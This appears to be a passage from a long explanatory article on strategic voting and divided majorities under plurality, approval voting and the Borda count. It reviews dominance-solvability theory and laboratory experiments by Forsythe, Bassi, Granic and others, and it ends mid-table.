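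Approval voting can also have more than one equilibrium. Durand and colleagues drew 10,000 electorates at random and looked for equilibria in which only voters' rankings matter, like the one that defeats C above. Among electorates with a Condorcet winner, only 0.1 percent had such an equilibrium that elected someone else. They also proved that the Condorcet winner always wins in equilibria where strength of preference matters too, provided that how strongly voters like their second choices follows the same symmetric distribution whatever their ranking.

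They then simulated campaigns that began with a random poll. At every later stage, some of the voters responded to a mixture of new and old polls. When there was a Condorcet winner, that candidate won 99.96 percent of the time under approval voting and 66.1 percent under plurality. A random first poll may have nothing to do with what voters want, and plurality voters who abandon a candidate because of it may never come back. Approval voters keep voting for their favourite, so later polls can correct the mistake. The plurality figure therefore reflects the danger of misleading early polls as much as the rule itself.

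These results favour approval voting, but they are less informative about an evenly divided majority facing a minority that is indifferent between its opponents. The 14-voter electorate has no Condorcet winner, so the theorems do not predict who wins. It has three equilibria under each rule, and its payoffs do not distinguish Orange from Green. Voters must base their expectations on something else, such as a poll, the last election or a party leader's endorsement. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) warns that several equilibria leave an election open to "focal manipulations", in which someone steers the result by drawing attention to one equilibrium. An endorsement that persuades Green voters that Orange is the stronger challenger can change the winner of a plurality election without changing anyone's preferences.

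The theory does not predict which equilibrium voters will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. When Forsythe and colleagues paid people according to this table, plurality elections usually became two-way races, while approval elections tended to stay close among all three candidates.

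## The experiment that favoured plurality

When an election has several equilibria, an experimenter cannot say in advance which ballots strategic voters should cast. Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, avoided this by using elections in which only one prediction remains after voters repeatedly rule out dominated ballots. Each election had five voters and four candidates and used plurality, approval voting or the Borda count. Bassi paid the subjects according to who won. This account relies on the article's abstract and later papers that discuss it, chiefly the summary by Ianovski and colleagues.

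Later papers describe the results differently. Butler and Lin (2020), in *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System*, report that the subjects were New York University students and that the experiment suggests plurality is "less manipulable and more socially efficient than approval". Bitan, Gal and colleagues, in *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, report that plurality led people to vote more strategically than the Borda count did.

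### Ruling out ballots in rounds

Bassi set out to test the kind of reasoning used by Niemi's sophisticated voters, who rule out dominated ballots in repeated rounds. Each round may leave more ballots dominated, because some were useful only against ballots already ruled out. If only one result is still possible at the end, game theorists call the election dominance-solvable.

Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, B, A. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1. Under sincere plurality voting, A and B tie with 2 votes each and C has 1. The table shows which ballots remain after each round.

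| Voters | Ranking | Plurality, round 1 | Plurality, round 2 | Approval, round 1 | Approval, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C | A or B | A | A, or A and B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | A or B | B | B, or A and B | B |
| 1 | C, B, A | B or C | B | C, or B and C | B and C |

Under plurality, the first round removes votes for a voter's last choice. C can then get at most one vote, while the other four go to A and B, so C cannot win. The supporters of A and B therefore have no reason to vote for anyone but their favourite. The last voter prefers C but does better by voting for B, which breaks a 2–2 tie and lets B win by 3 to 2.

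Under approval voting, the first round leaves every voter approving their favourite and not their last choice. A and B therefore have at least 2 votes each, and C has exactly 1. In the second round, A's and B's supporters stop approving their second choices, because those votes could only help their favourite's one serious rival. C's supporter adds B, whom they prefer to A. B wins with 3 votes to A's 2 and C's 1.

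B wins under both rules, and only the last voter's ballot differs between them. That voter must abandon C under plurality, which is insincere, but approves both B and C under approval voting, which is sincere.

The Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second when there are three candidates, is harder to reason about. A's supporters may want to rank C second to keep points from B, and B's supporters may want to do the same to keep points from A. These ballots survive the first round. If all four majority voters cast them and the last voter is sincere, C wins with 6 points to B's 5 and A's 4. C can therefore still win after the first round, even though four of the five voters like C least.

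### When one prediction remains

Dhillon and Lockwood (1999), in *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable*, worked out when the procedure leaves a single result under plurality, assuming that no voter is indifferent between different results. With three candidates, it always does so if more than two-thirds of voters rank the same candidate last. The five-voter election meets this condition, because four of the five voters rank C last. With four candidates, the procedure leaves a single result if more than three-quarters of voters agree on the worst candidate and more than two-thirds agree on the worst of the remaining three.

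*Scoring Rule Voting Games and Dominance Solvability*, by Buenrostro and Dhillon (2003), extended the analysis to other rules for three candidates. Suppose a ballot gives 1 point to its first candidate, *s* points to its second and none to its third, with *s* less than one-half. The procedure leaves one result if the share of voters who agree on the worst candidate is greater than

(2 − *s*) / (3(1 − *s*)).

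For plurality, *s* is 0 and the threshold is two-thirds. As *s* approaches one-half, its value under the Borda count, the threshold rises to 100 percent. For the Borda count itself, the condition requires every voter to agree on the worst candidate, and an odd number of voters then guarantees a single result.

Approval voting needs no more agreement than plurality. If more than two-thirds of voters rank C last, fewer than a third can approve C after the first round. The voters who rank C last each approve their favourite, A or B, so more than a third of the electorate approves at least one of the two. C therefore cannot win, and everyone can treat the election as a contest between A and B.

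### How far ahead people think

Few people carry this reasoning very far. Buenrostro and Dhillon cite experiments on other games in which subjects rarely chose dominated actions but usually stopped after one to three rounds of deletion. Bassi therefore analysed the votes with a level-*k* model, which allows people to think different numbers of steps ahead.

Elkind, Grandi and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation*, explain how such models work. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player gives a best response on the assumption that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Many applications have level-0 players choose at random, but Elkind and colleagues think it more natural in elections to treat them as people who always vote sincerely. (Bitan and colleagues number the levels differently: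 their level-0 voter already gives a best response to sincere votes.)

Level-*k* reasoning starts from a guess about what others will do, whereas deletion starts from what they could sensibly do. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, make this distinction in a game where players pick numbers up to 100 and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who says that no number above 66 makes sense is reasoning by dominance, but one who won't go above 34 because they expect an average of 50 is not. Likewise, the last voter in the five-voter election might cast the same ballot for B either because C cannot win or because they expect sincere votes to leave A and B tied.

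The next table shows the results when all five voters are at the same level. A voter who cannot improve the result casts the same ballot as at the level below. Approval voting has two columns because a level-0 voter has more than one sincere ballot.

| Level | Plurality | Approval, starting with favourites only | Approval, starting with top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 2, B 2, C 1: tie | A 2, B 2, C 1: tie | A 4, B 5, C 1: B wins |
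| 1 | A 2, B 3, C 0: B wins | A 2, B 3, C 1: B wins | A 4, B 3, C 1: A wins |
| 2 | A 2, B 3, C 0: B wins | A 2, B 3, C 1: B wins | A 2, B 3, C 1: B wins |

If voters start by approving two candidates, A's supporters see at level 1 that they can hurt B by truncating. B's supporters truncate only at level 2, because at level 1 they assume that everyone else is sincere, in which case B would win. Voters can therefore need one more step of reasoning under approval voting than under plurality to reach the prediction. If they all stop at level 1, the Condorcet winner loses.

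In elections that are not dominance-solvable, extra steps of reasoning may never settle on one set of votes. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters who must each name exactly two candidates, with ties broken alphabetically. Two voters rank the candidates B, C, A, one ranks them A, C, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. C wins if everyone is sincere. Either of the two B supporters can elect B by naming A instead of C, but if both do so, A wins, which is the worst result for both. At level 1 they both switch, and A wins. At level 2 each expects the other to switch, so both vote sincerely and C wins. At level 3 they both switch again.

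Elkind and colleagues prefer a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. In the basic model, a level-2 voter assumes that nobody votes sincerely without thinking about the result, but in real elections some people do. In Florida in 2000, 97,488 people voted for Nader, although only 537 votes separated Bush from Gore.

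### More strategic and more sincere

Bassi found that behaviour differed significantly between the three rules. Voters chose their best response most often under plurality, where they also voted most sincerely. Under the Borda count, they voted least sincerely but without finding the best response. Approval voting fell between the two on both measures.

A strategic vote can also be sincere if "strategic" means a best response. Dellis and Kröger (2024) define it this way in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting*, and separate sincere from non-sincere strategic voting. In the five-voter election, four voters are predicted to vote for their favourites under plurality, so only C's supporter has to choose between voting sincerely and voting strategically.

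Insincere votes, however, are not always well chosen. When Dellis and Kröger tested instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the weakest are eliminated in turn, people often swapped their top two candidates instead of voting sincerely or working out the best ballot. Bitan and colleagues had 335 people play a game in which groups of three players, some of them computer programs, ranked four budget items together. Over five rounds, people moved away from truthful ballots, but this did not necessarily improve their scores. The Borda voters in Bassi's experiment seem to have had the same trouble.

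Counting best responses can also make people look more strategic than they are. Suppose all five voters in the example vote sincerely, without considering how others will vote. Under plurality, four of the five ballots match the prediction for strategic voters. Under approval voting, four match if everyone approves only their favourite, but only one matches if everyone approves two candidates. Sincere voters could therefore produce Bassi's finding of more best responses under plurality than under approval voting. Level-*k* analysis can distinguish sincere voters from strategic ones only in elections where they would cast different ballots.

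Random voting would also make plurality look the most sincere rule. With four candidates, a random plurality ballot would go to the voter's favourite one time in 4. A random approval ballot, chosen from the 14 that approve someone but not everyone, would be sincere 3 times in 14. A random Borda ranking would be sincere one time in 24. Careless voting alone would therefore put the rules in the order that Bassi found, so a fair comparison of sincerity has to allow for it.

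### Whether plurality was less manipulable

Butler and Lin's phrase "less manipulable" fits the experiment only if manipulation means voting insincerely. If it means choosing a ballot for its expected effect, the many best responses suggest the opposite, in line with Bitan and colleagues' reading. Some of those ballots, though, may have come from people who just voted for their favourite.

Even the comparison of sincerity depends on how sincerity is defined, and Bassi's abstract does not define it. By the usual definition, if everyone in the example voted as predicted, all five approval ballots would be sincere, compared with four of the five plurality ballots. Weber's stricter definition could reverse that ordering.

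Because the experimenter chose the preferences, the experiment also does not show how often voters have an opportunity to manipulate, which Green-Armytage counted. Buenrostro and Dhillon suggest another standard, dominance solvability. They link it to manipulability because, when a voting game is dominance solvable, strategic voters elect the Condorcet winner under most of the rules they studied. Approval voting does quite well by this standard, and the Borda count does badly.

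### Whether plurality was more efficient

The claim about efficiency holds for one of the experiment's two measures. Plurality did better than approval voting and the Borda count on the subjects' total payoffs, but worse on Condorcet efficiency.

Total payoffs depend heavily on the amounts the experimenter chooses. Suppose each voter in the five-voter election earns 10 if their first choice wins, 6 if their second choice wins and nothing otherwise. Total payoffs are then 38 if B wins and 32 if A wins. Now suppose a first choice still earns 10, but A's supporters earn 2 if B wins, B's supporters earn 8 if A wins, and the last voter earns 1 if B wins. The totals become 25 if B wins and 36 if A wins. The rankings have not changed, so the predicted ballots are the same and B should still win. But a rule under which voters cast the predicted ballots looks efficient with the first set of payoffs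 and inefficient with the second.

The small number of voters may have lowered plurality's Condorcet efficiency. Dhillon and Lockwood proved that every dominance-solvable plurality election with at least four voters has a Condorcet winner, but the predicted winner is not always that candidate. If the electorate grows large enough while each ranking keeps the same share of voters, the predicted winner is always a Condorcet winner. Some of plurality's failures with five voters might therefore disappear in a larger group that reasoned equally well. Elkind and colleagues doubt that a larger group could reason this well, because the number of voters makes the reasoning impossible in all but very simple cases.

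### The elections left out

Bassi used only dominance-solvable elections, which gave her a clear standard for judging each ballot but favoured plurality. In a three-candidate race, a candidate needs at least a third of the first choices to win under sincere plurality voting, so a candidate whom more than two-thirds of voters rank last cannot win. Dhillon and Lockwood showed that such a race is never dominance-solvable under plurality when the share of voters who agree on the worst candidate is clearly below two-thirds. In large three-candidate elections, choosing solvable cases therefore excludes nearly every case in which a divided majority could let the Condorcet loser win under plurality.

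Their four-candidate condition has a similar effect, because if more than three-quarters of voters rank a candidate last, fewer than a quarter can rank that candidate first. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary in a group of five, so some of Bassi's elections may have involved more disagreement.

In the 14-voter electorate of Forsythe and colleagues, only 8 voters (57 percent) ranked Blue last, and deletion stops after one round. Deletion also stops after one round in the seven-voter elections in *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016). In those elections, plurality almost never elected the Condorcet winner when voters did not know each other's preferences.

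## Laboratory elections with a divided majority

A divided majority can lose even when voters know each other's preferences, because its members still have to settle on one candidate. Forsythe and colleagues tested how well people do this under plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. They used the 14-voter electorate described earlier, with four Orange, four Green and six Blue voters. Blue is the Condorcet loser but wins under plurality if everyone votes for their favourite.

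### The experiment

The subjects were 168 students at the University of Iowa, in six sessions of 28. Each rule had one session with polls and one without. In each session, the experimenters divided the subjects into two groups of 14, and each group held eight elections in a row with the same candidates. They then shuffled the subjects into new groups for a second series, and again for a third. That made 48 elections per session and 288 in all.

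After every election, each subject earned the amount the payoff table gave for the winner. Subjects earned $24.09 on average. Everyone saw the whole table, so each subject knew how many voters preferred each candidate and how much was at stake for those voters, but not which people in the room had which preferences.

The table gave the majority no basis for choosing between Orange and Green. Before each new series, the experimenters also rearranged the table and renamed the candidates, so subjects who had learned to elect Orange in one series could not carry the habit into the next, although they could still recognise Blue from the payoffs. The order of the names on the ballot remained a possible hint, and it had sometimes mattered in an earlier experiment by the same team.

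In the sessions with polls, subjects filled in a polling form before each election, under the same voting rule as the election. The experimenters wrote the totals on a blackboard. Subjects did not have to vote as they had answered in the poll, and they could leave the form or the ballot blank.

### How often the Condorcet loser won

The table shows Blue's share of victories in percent. A two-way tie for first place counts as half a victory and a three-way tie as a third.

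| Rule | No polls, elections 1–4 | No polls, elections 5–8 | No polls, all | With polls, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 39.6 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Approval | 24.3 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 14.6 |
| Borda | 5.6 | 13.9 | 9.7 | 11.1 |

Sincere voters would have elected Blue in every plurality election, so strategic voting defeated Blue in about three-quarters of them. Under the Borda count, strategic voting helped Blue instead. As *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) notes, the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser if the ballots give voters' true rankings, so Blue could win only because some voters did not give theirs. Under approval voting, sincere ballots can either elect or defeat Blue, so they provide no such baseline for judging the effect of strategic voting.

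Plurality elected Blue most often, but the evidence that the rules differ is weak. A test for any difference among the three gave a p-value of 0.10, so differences at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the rule had no effect. Comparing plurality with the other two rules combined gave a p-value of 0.064. Forsythe and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Condorcet losers won "significantly more often" under plurality.

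There were only six sessions, two for each rule, and each counts as one observation because people in the same session influenced one another. Blue did better in both plurality sessions than in either approval session, and better in both approval sessions than in either Borda session. This is the strongest result these tests could have given with so few sessions.

Each of Blue's victories also cost the whole group only a dollar, so average payoff efficiency without polls was about 98.2 percent under plurality and 98.7 percent under approval voting. In these elections, the two rules differed substantially in how often they kept out the Condorcet loser but hardly at all in total payoffs.

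### How plurality groups learned to coordinate

Plurality's problems occurred mostly in the early elections of a series. In the first elections without polls, when groups had no history to go on, Blue won four of six under plurality and none of six under approval voting. In the second half of the series, Blue's share was about the same under all three rules. These numbers are small, and one two-way tie changes the share for half a series by two percentage points, but they suggest that plurality voters needed practice to defeat Blue, while approval voters could do so from the first election.

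The groups learned from the previous result. In one plurality group, Blue won the first election by a single vote over Green, with Orange well behind. This showed Orange's supporters that Green was the stronger challenger to Blue, and Green won the remaining seven elections. Two other groups settled on a candidate in much the same way. Across both plurality sessions, with and without polls, only 14 of the 96 elections did not fit one of the coordinated equilibria, and only 3 of those 14 came in the second half of a series.

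A few voters could still prevent the majority from coordinating. In one group, two Orange supporters would not switch to Green, which left Green with only 6 of the 8 majority votes. Blue also had 6 votes, and the two candidates tied in six consecutive elections. That group accounted for 5 of Blue's 12.5 victories in the plurality session without polls.

In another group, Blue's supporters broke up a majority that had already coordinated on Green. Green had won two elections in a row when several Blue voters switched to Orange in the fifth. Orange came second, which encouraged some Orange supporters who had been voting for Green to return to it. Green and Blue then tied in the next two elections. A Blue voter who votes for Orange is casting a dominated ballot if only one election matters, but here those votes helped draw Orange supporters away from Green in the next one. Dowding and van Hees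 would call this insincere manipulation. Their proof that plurality never makes such manipulation necessary applies to a single election, not to a series like this one.

### Two-way and three-way races

Without polls, the candidates in first, second and third place received on average 52, 38 and 10 percent of the votes under plurality, 38, 33 and 29 percent under approval voting, and 39, 33 and 28 percent under the Borda count. Polls changed these shares very little. In the last election of each series, the gap between second and third place averaged 31 percentage points under plurality, 8 under approval voting and 3 under the Borda count, a statistically significant difference between the rules.

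Plurality voters produced the two-way races that Duverger's law predicts, while approval voters usually kept all three candidates close. The winner also varied more across approval elections than across plurality elections. Blue remained competitive under approval voting but never won by more than one vote, with or without polls.

A divided majority also learns to concentrate its votes under majority runoff. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, by Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, compared this rule with plurality and found similar coordination under both.

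*Multiple votes, ballot truncation and the two-party system* (Dellis, D'Evelyn and Sherstyuk, 2011) examines how giving voters several votes affects two-party competition. The effect depends largely on whether voters may leave some votes unused. Suppose each of the 14 voters had to vote for exactly two candidates. An Orange voter who wanted to avoid voting for Green would have to vote for Blue, and if all eight majority voters avoided the other majority candidate in this way, Blue would win with 14 votes. Approval voters can leave the second vote unused. Because they can all vote for just one candidate, approval voting permits every result that plurality does, including a two-candidate race.

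### What the majority voters put on their ballots

The next table shows how the Orange and Green voters voted, in percent. Dominated ballots are those that would be dominated in a single election, including blank ones.

| Ballot | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: favourite | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| Plurality: second choice | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Plurality: dominated | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Approval: favourite only | 40.6 | 56.5 |
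| Approval: favourite and second choice | 46.4 | 36.5 |
| Approval: dominated | 13.0 | 7.0 |

Full coordination in a plurality election requires four of the eight majority voters, or 50 percent, to vote for their second choice. In the laboratory, 36.5 percent did so, a large share of that 50 percent.

Bassi found that people voted most sincerely under plurality. When these elections were held without polls, however, 87 percent of the majority voters' approval ballots were sincere, compared with 60 percent of their plurality ballots. This counts both undominated approval ballots as sincere, following the usual definition. A majority voter has one sincere ballot out of four under plurality and two out of eight under approval voting. Someone who picked at random would therefore be sincere a quarter of the time under either rule, so random voting does not explain the gap.

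Weber's definition reverses the comparison. The three possible payoffs to a majority voter average $1.03, and a second choice pays $1.20, so a voter who is sincere by this definition approves both the first and second choices. Only 46.4 percent did so under approval voting, while 60.2 percent voted sincerely under plurality.

Under approval voting, majority voters also approved only one of their two candidates more often than in the three-way equilibrium, in which about 65 percent of them approve both and Blue wins about 8 percent of the time. In the session without polls, fewer than half approved both, which helped Blue win 19 percent of the time.

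Blue might have done even better if its supporters had voted more carefully. Under approval voting, their only sensible ballot was a vote for Blue alone, but they cast other ballots 21.9 percent of the time without polls and 19.4 percent with them. Each of those ballots either withheld a vote from Blue or gave one to an opponent. Under plurality, the figures were 12.5 and 5.2 percent, and some of those votes were meant to lure other voters.

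### When each camp votes as one

Earlier experiments by Dan Felsenthal, Amnon Rapoport and Zeev Maoz, published in 1988 and 1991, simplified the majority's problem by having one person vote on behalf of a whole camp. According to Forsythe and colleagues, each subject's ballot counted as many times as the camp had members. These subjects often voted strategically, supporting a candidate they liked less when they believed their favourite was unlikely to win.

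If one subject decided for each camp, approval voting would turn the 14-voter election into the game of chicken from the Burr dilemma. Either majority camp could keep Blue out on its own by approving both majority candidates. Under plurality, the two camps would have to vote for the same candidate to keep Blue out.

Forsythe and colleagues objected to models that assume each camp votes as a bloc, which real camps do not do. Slightly changing the preferences of a few members can break up a bloc and completely change the prediction. In their own experiment, voters with identical payoffs often cast different ballots. No bloc model could produce the two stubborn Orange supporters, who were enough to undo the efforts of the other six majority voters.

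### Polls that help and polls that mislead

Under plurality, a poll can give the majority the public signal it lacks about which of its candidates is stronger. *Three-way Experimental Election Results* (Rietz 2008), a survey of plurality experiments with this design, points out that only the relative strength of Orange and Green matters in selecting an equilibrium, not how strong Blue looks.

Forsythe and colleagues' results fit this closely. In 44 of the 48 plurality polls, one majority candidate led the other, and that candidate won or tied for first place in 41 of the elections that followed. Orange and Green tied in the remaining four polls. With the majority still divided, Blue won three of those elections and tied for first in the fourth.

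Plurality polls also predicted results well. In 43 of the 48 elections, a candidate who led the poll or tied for the lead went on to win or tie for first. Four of the five exceptions came in the first two elections of a series. Two groups used the polls to take turns, electing Orange and Green alternately. Orange and Green voters in these groups averaged $1.40 per election. If a group always elected the same one of the two, that candidate's voters would earn $1.60 per election and the other's $1.20.

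Voters coordinated just as readily in other plurality experiments. Endersby and Shaw (2009), in *Strategic Voting in Plurality Elections*, gave subjects the results of two polls before each vote. With two alternatives, subjects voted sincerely, but with three or more they quickly narrowed the field to two. In *Multicandidate Elections*, voters who knew the distribution of preferences coordinated overwhelmingly behind one candidate, who nearly always won, while those who were unsure of it mostly voted sincerely.

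Approval polls worked differently because they mainly showed the majority how much of a threat Blue was. When Blue led a poll, more majority voters approved both Orange and Green, and Blue fell back. When Blue trailed, more of them approved only their favorite, and Blue recovered. Their response therefore tended to make the poll wrong. Of the 43 approval polls with a single leader, only 23 were followed by an outright win for that leader, and 10 were followed by an outright win for another candidate.

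Once voters understand this, they have a reason to lie in the polls. Under approval voting, a Blue supporter wants Blue to look harmless, so that majority voters will approve only their first choice. An Orange supporter wants Blue to look threatening, so that Green's supporters will approve Orange as well. Under plurality, an Orange supporter wants Orange to look strong, and can help by answering truthfully. The table gives the percentage of poll answers that would have been dominated as votes, a rough measure of misreporting.

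| Rule | Majority voters | Blue voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| Approval | 23.2 | 49.3 |
| Borda | 57.6 | 72.2 |

Under every rule, Blue's supporters stood to gain from confusing the majority, and they misreported the most in the polls. Under the Borda count, they usually left the polling form blank. The tactic was so obvious that the majority seems to have ignored the polls. Blue came last in 26 of the 48 polls but won or tied for first in only four of the elections that followed.

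Despite the misreporting, Blue won less often under approval voting with polls (14.6 percent) than without them (19.1 percent), even though fewer majority voters approved both candidates. Even distorted polls may have helped these voters judge when Blue was a threat, which is when a second approval is most useful. However, the two sessions had different subjects, so the difference could also be due to chance.

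If everyone trusted the latest approval poll and responded to it in the same way, the majority could be worse off. Suppose a poll of the 14 voters gives Blue 6 votes and Orange and Green 4 each. All eight majority voters then approve both Orange and Green, and the next poll shows 8 votes for each of them and 6 for Blue. Blue now looks beaten, so the majority voters go back to approving only their favorite. The totals return to where they began, and the winner depends on when the polling stops.

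*Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) proves that repeated polls can cycle even when there is a Condorcet winner. In its example, 12 voters choose among three candidates and respond to each poll using a version of the leader rule that allows for ties. Starting from four of the six possible orders of the candidates, the polls eventually alternate between the Condorcet winner and a candidate whom seven of the 12 voters like least, so the winner depends on whether the number of polls is odd or even. The other two orders lead to stable results, with the Condorcet winner elected in one and the runner-up in the other.

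The subjects in Iowa had one poll before each election. They did not fully trust it, and they did not all react to it in the same way. Blue led five of their approval polls, but lost four of the elections that followed and tied for first in the other one.

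## Laboratory elections in which voters lack information

Granic ran elections in which some voters did not know how preferences were distributed, which the Iowa subjects had known from the start. Granic's design also included a fourth candidate whom everyone ranked second. In the Iowa elections, any majority that defeated Blue elected one of the two best candidates, whereas Granic's groups could defeat the Condorcet loser and still fail to elect the best candidate.

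### Public and private preferences

The 336 subjects at the University of Konstanz in Germany voted in groups of seven under plurality, approval voting or the Borda count. As in Iowa, there were three series of eight elections, with new groups and relabelled candidates each time. Subjects earned points according to who won, and 100 points were worth 60 euro cents. Granic varied the payoffs below by up to five points without changing anyone's ranking.

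| Voters | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A supporters | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 B supporters | 40 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 C supporters | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| **Total for all 7** | **440** | **460** | **500** | **560** |

D is the Condorcet winner, beating A and C by 5 to 2 and B by 4 to 3, and also gives the group the largest total payoff. B is the Condorcet loser, losing to each of the others by 4 to 3. A group that elects A to keep out B satisfies a majority but earns even less in total than if B had won.

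Half of the subjects saw the whole table. The others saw only their own payoffs and the vote totals from their group's earlier elections. Each combination of voting rule and information had two sessions and produced 192 elections, except plurality with public preferences, where a computer error reduced the number to 160. The next table gives each candidate's share of wins in percent, with ties divided equally, and the average welfare score. That score is 1 when the winner has the largest total payoff and 0 when it has the smallest, so C scores 0.5 and B about 0.17.

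| Rule | Preferences | A | B | C | D | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Public | 2 | 17 | 6 | 75 | 0.84 |
| Approval | Private | 5 | 24 | 8 | 62 | 0.73 |
| Borda | Public | 7 | 7 | 13 | 73 | 0.83 |
| Borda | Private | 5 | 9 | 14 | 72 | 0.83 |
| Plurality | Public | 7 | 35 | 4 | 54 | 0.63 |
| Plurality | Private | 19 | 47 | 25 | 9 | 0.36 |

Plurality produced the lowest total payoffs, whereas Bassi had found that it produced the highest. It was also the worst at electing the Condorcet winner and at keeping the Condorcet loser from winning. Making preferences private reduced D's share of wins by 13 percentage points under approval voting and by 45 points under plurality.

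The welfare score exaggerates the differences in money, because even a win for A earns the group 79 percent of what a win for D would. The shares of wins and the payoffs in the table imply a payoff efficiency of about 96 percent for approval voting with public preferences and 94 percent with private ones, compared with about 92 and 85 percent for plurality. Picking the winner by lottery would average 87.5 percent, so plurality voters who didn't know each other's preferences did slightly worse than chance.

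When preferences were public, the difference between the rules nearly disappeared as voters gained experience. In the last election of the third series, D won 79 percent of the time under approval voting, 85 percent under the Borda count and 75 percent under plurality, and these differences were not significant (p = 0.88). With only eight groups per rule, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Across the last elections of all three series, D won 84 percent of the time under approval voting and 65 percent under plurality.

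When preferences were private, D continued to win more often under approval voting than under plurality. In the last election of the third series, D won 69 percent of the time under approval voting and 38 percent under plurality. The evidence for a difference is also stronger. In the first series, before any subjects had changed groups, the gap was one that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

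### Why plurality hides the best candidate

If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, B gets 3 votes, A and C get 2 each and D gets none. An A supporter who sees these totals but not the payoffs learns that B leads and that C is tied with A. Voting for C looks like a sensible way to stop B. The totals don't show that the C supporters prefer D to A, or that the B supporters also like D, so switching to D looks like a wasted vote.

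Most groups behaved accordingly. With private preferences, at least 83 percent of each type of voter began a series by voting for their favourite. The majority then learned to defeat B, usually by electing A or C. In the median group, B won 88 percent of the first two elections of a series and neither of the last two. Supporters of A voted for their third choice, C, 24 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when preferences were public. In 16 of the 24 groups, D never won or even tied for first. In three others, D won or tied in most of the last four elections, so a group could learn to elect D under plurality, but only if some voters tried a candidate with no visible support.

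Under approval voting, D's support can appear in the first count. If everyone approves their top two candidates, D gets 7 votes, B gets 3, and A and C get 2 each. But if everyone approved only their favourite, the totals would be the same as under plurality, and if everyone approved their top three, C would tie with D.

In practice, enough voters did approve D. With private preferences, majority voters approved exactly their top two candidates on just over half of their ballots, and B supporters did so on 29 percent of theirs. D averaged more than 3.5 votes in approval elections and about 0.7 in plurality elections. Under the Borda count, D wins immediately if everyone votes sincerely, with 14 points to C's 11, B's 9 and A's 8.

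Given the contrast between public and private preferences, Granic proposes keeping plurality elections but using approval voting or the Borda count in the polls beforehand, so that voters learn which candidates have broad second-choice support. The experiment did not test such polls. Forsythe and colleagues' subjects often misreported their preferences in polls, so some of the benefit might disappear once voters realised that their answers could affect the election.

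The choice of candidates also helped approval voting and the Borda count, because D was everybody's second choice but nobody's favourite, and a plurality ballot cannot record a second choice. In three experiments with 5,820 participants in total, *Voting for Compromises* found a similar pattern in small, medium-sized and large electorates. Plurality often selected options that served some voters' selfish interests, while approval voting and the Borda count favoured fair and efficient ones. These two rules differed when efficiency benefited a majority at the expense of equality.

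### What information did to sincerity

In Granic's experiment, 96.1 percent of ballots under approval voting were sincere when preferences were private and 87.3 percent when they were public. These figures include a few ballots that approved everyone. Under plurality, A and C supporters voted for their favourites 67 percent of the time when preferences were private and 29 percent when they were public. In the last two elections of a series with public preferences, the figure was 16 percent.

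| A and C supporters' plurality votes | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| For their favourite | 29% | 67% |
| For D, their second choice | 61% | 11% |
| For another candidate | 10% | 22% |

Plurality therefore worked much better when voters abandoned their favourites. If insincere votes count as manipulation, information increased manipulation under plurality, but it also raised D's share of wins from 9 to 54 percent. This supports judging manipulation by its outcomes. Approval voters could elect D without abandoning their favourites.

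Some approval voters abandoned their favourites anyway. When preferences were public, A supporters approved only D on 11 percent of their ballots. These ballots were dominated because they left out A. Most dominated ballots in the experiment were cast when the winner had a large lead in the current or previous election, and a better ballot would not have changed the result.

As in Iowa, Weber's stricter definition reverses the comparison, making sincere voting less common under approval voting than under plurality. The four possible payoffs average 70 points and D is worth 80 to everyone, so a voter who is sincere in Weber's sense approves exactly two candidates. About 42 percent of all approval ballots did this, whether preferences were public or private. Under plurality, 53 percent of all votes went to the voter's favourite when preferences were public and 76 percent when they were private.

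### A majority with a shared goal

Granic's voters know their own preferences but may not know those of other voters. A majority can also split because its members have different evidence about which candidate is better. For instance, members of a party might all want the more competent of two candidates but have heard different things about them. Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, modelled this situation and tested the model in the laboratory.

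In the experiment, 12 majority voters chose among three candidates, A, B and C, shown to the subjects as colours. The computer cast either 7 or 9 votes for C. Before each election, it also picked one of two jars at random without telling the voters which. Jar A held six balls for A and three for B, and jar B held the reverse. Each voter privately saw one ball drawn at random from the chosen jar, so the ball matched the jar two times in three. Every voter earned 200 euro cents if the winner matched the jar, 110 if the other majority candidate won and 20 if C won.

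Someone who saw all 12 balls could identify the right candidate about 88 percent of the time, and electing that person's choice would earn each voter 189 cents on average. Voters who each see one ball can combine their evidence only by voting.

Under plurality, they can do this by each voting for the candidate on their own ball. The right candidate then gets 8 of the 12 majority votes on average, which is barely enough to beat 7 votes for C and not enough to beat 9. Alternatively, all 12 can vote for A regardless of their balls. C then cannot win, but the voters have ignored their evidence, and A is the right candidate only half of the time. Under approval voting, they can combine the two approaches, with some voters approving both A and B and the rest approving only the candidate on their own ball.

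| What the majority does | Votes for C | Right candidate wins | Other majority candidate wins | C wins | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: each follows their ball | 7 | 73% | 4% | 23% | 155 |
| Plurality: each follows their ball | 9 | 29% | Under 1% | 71% | 72 |
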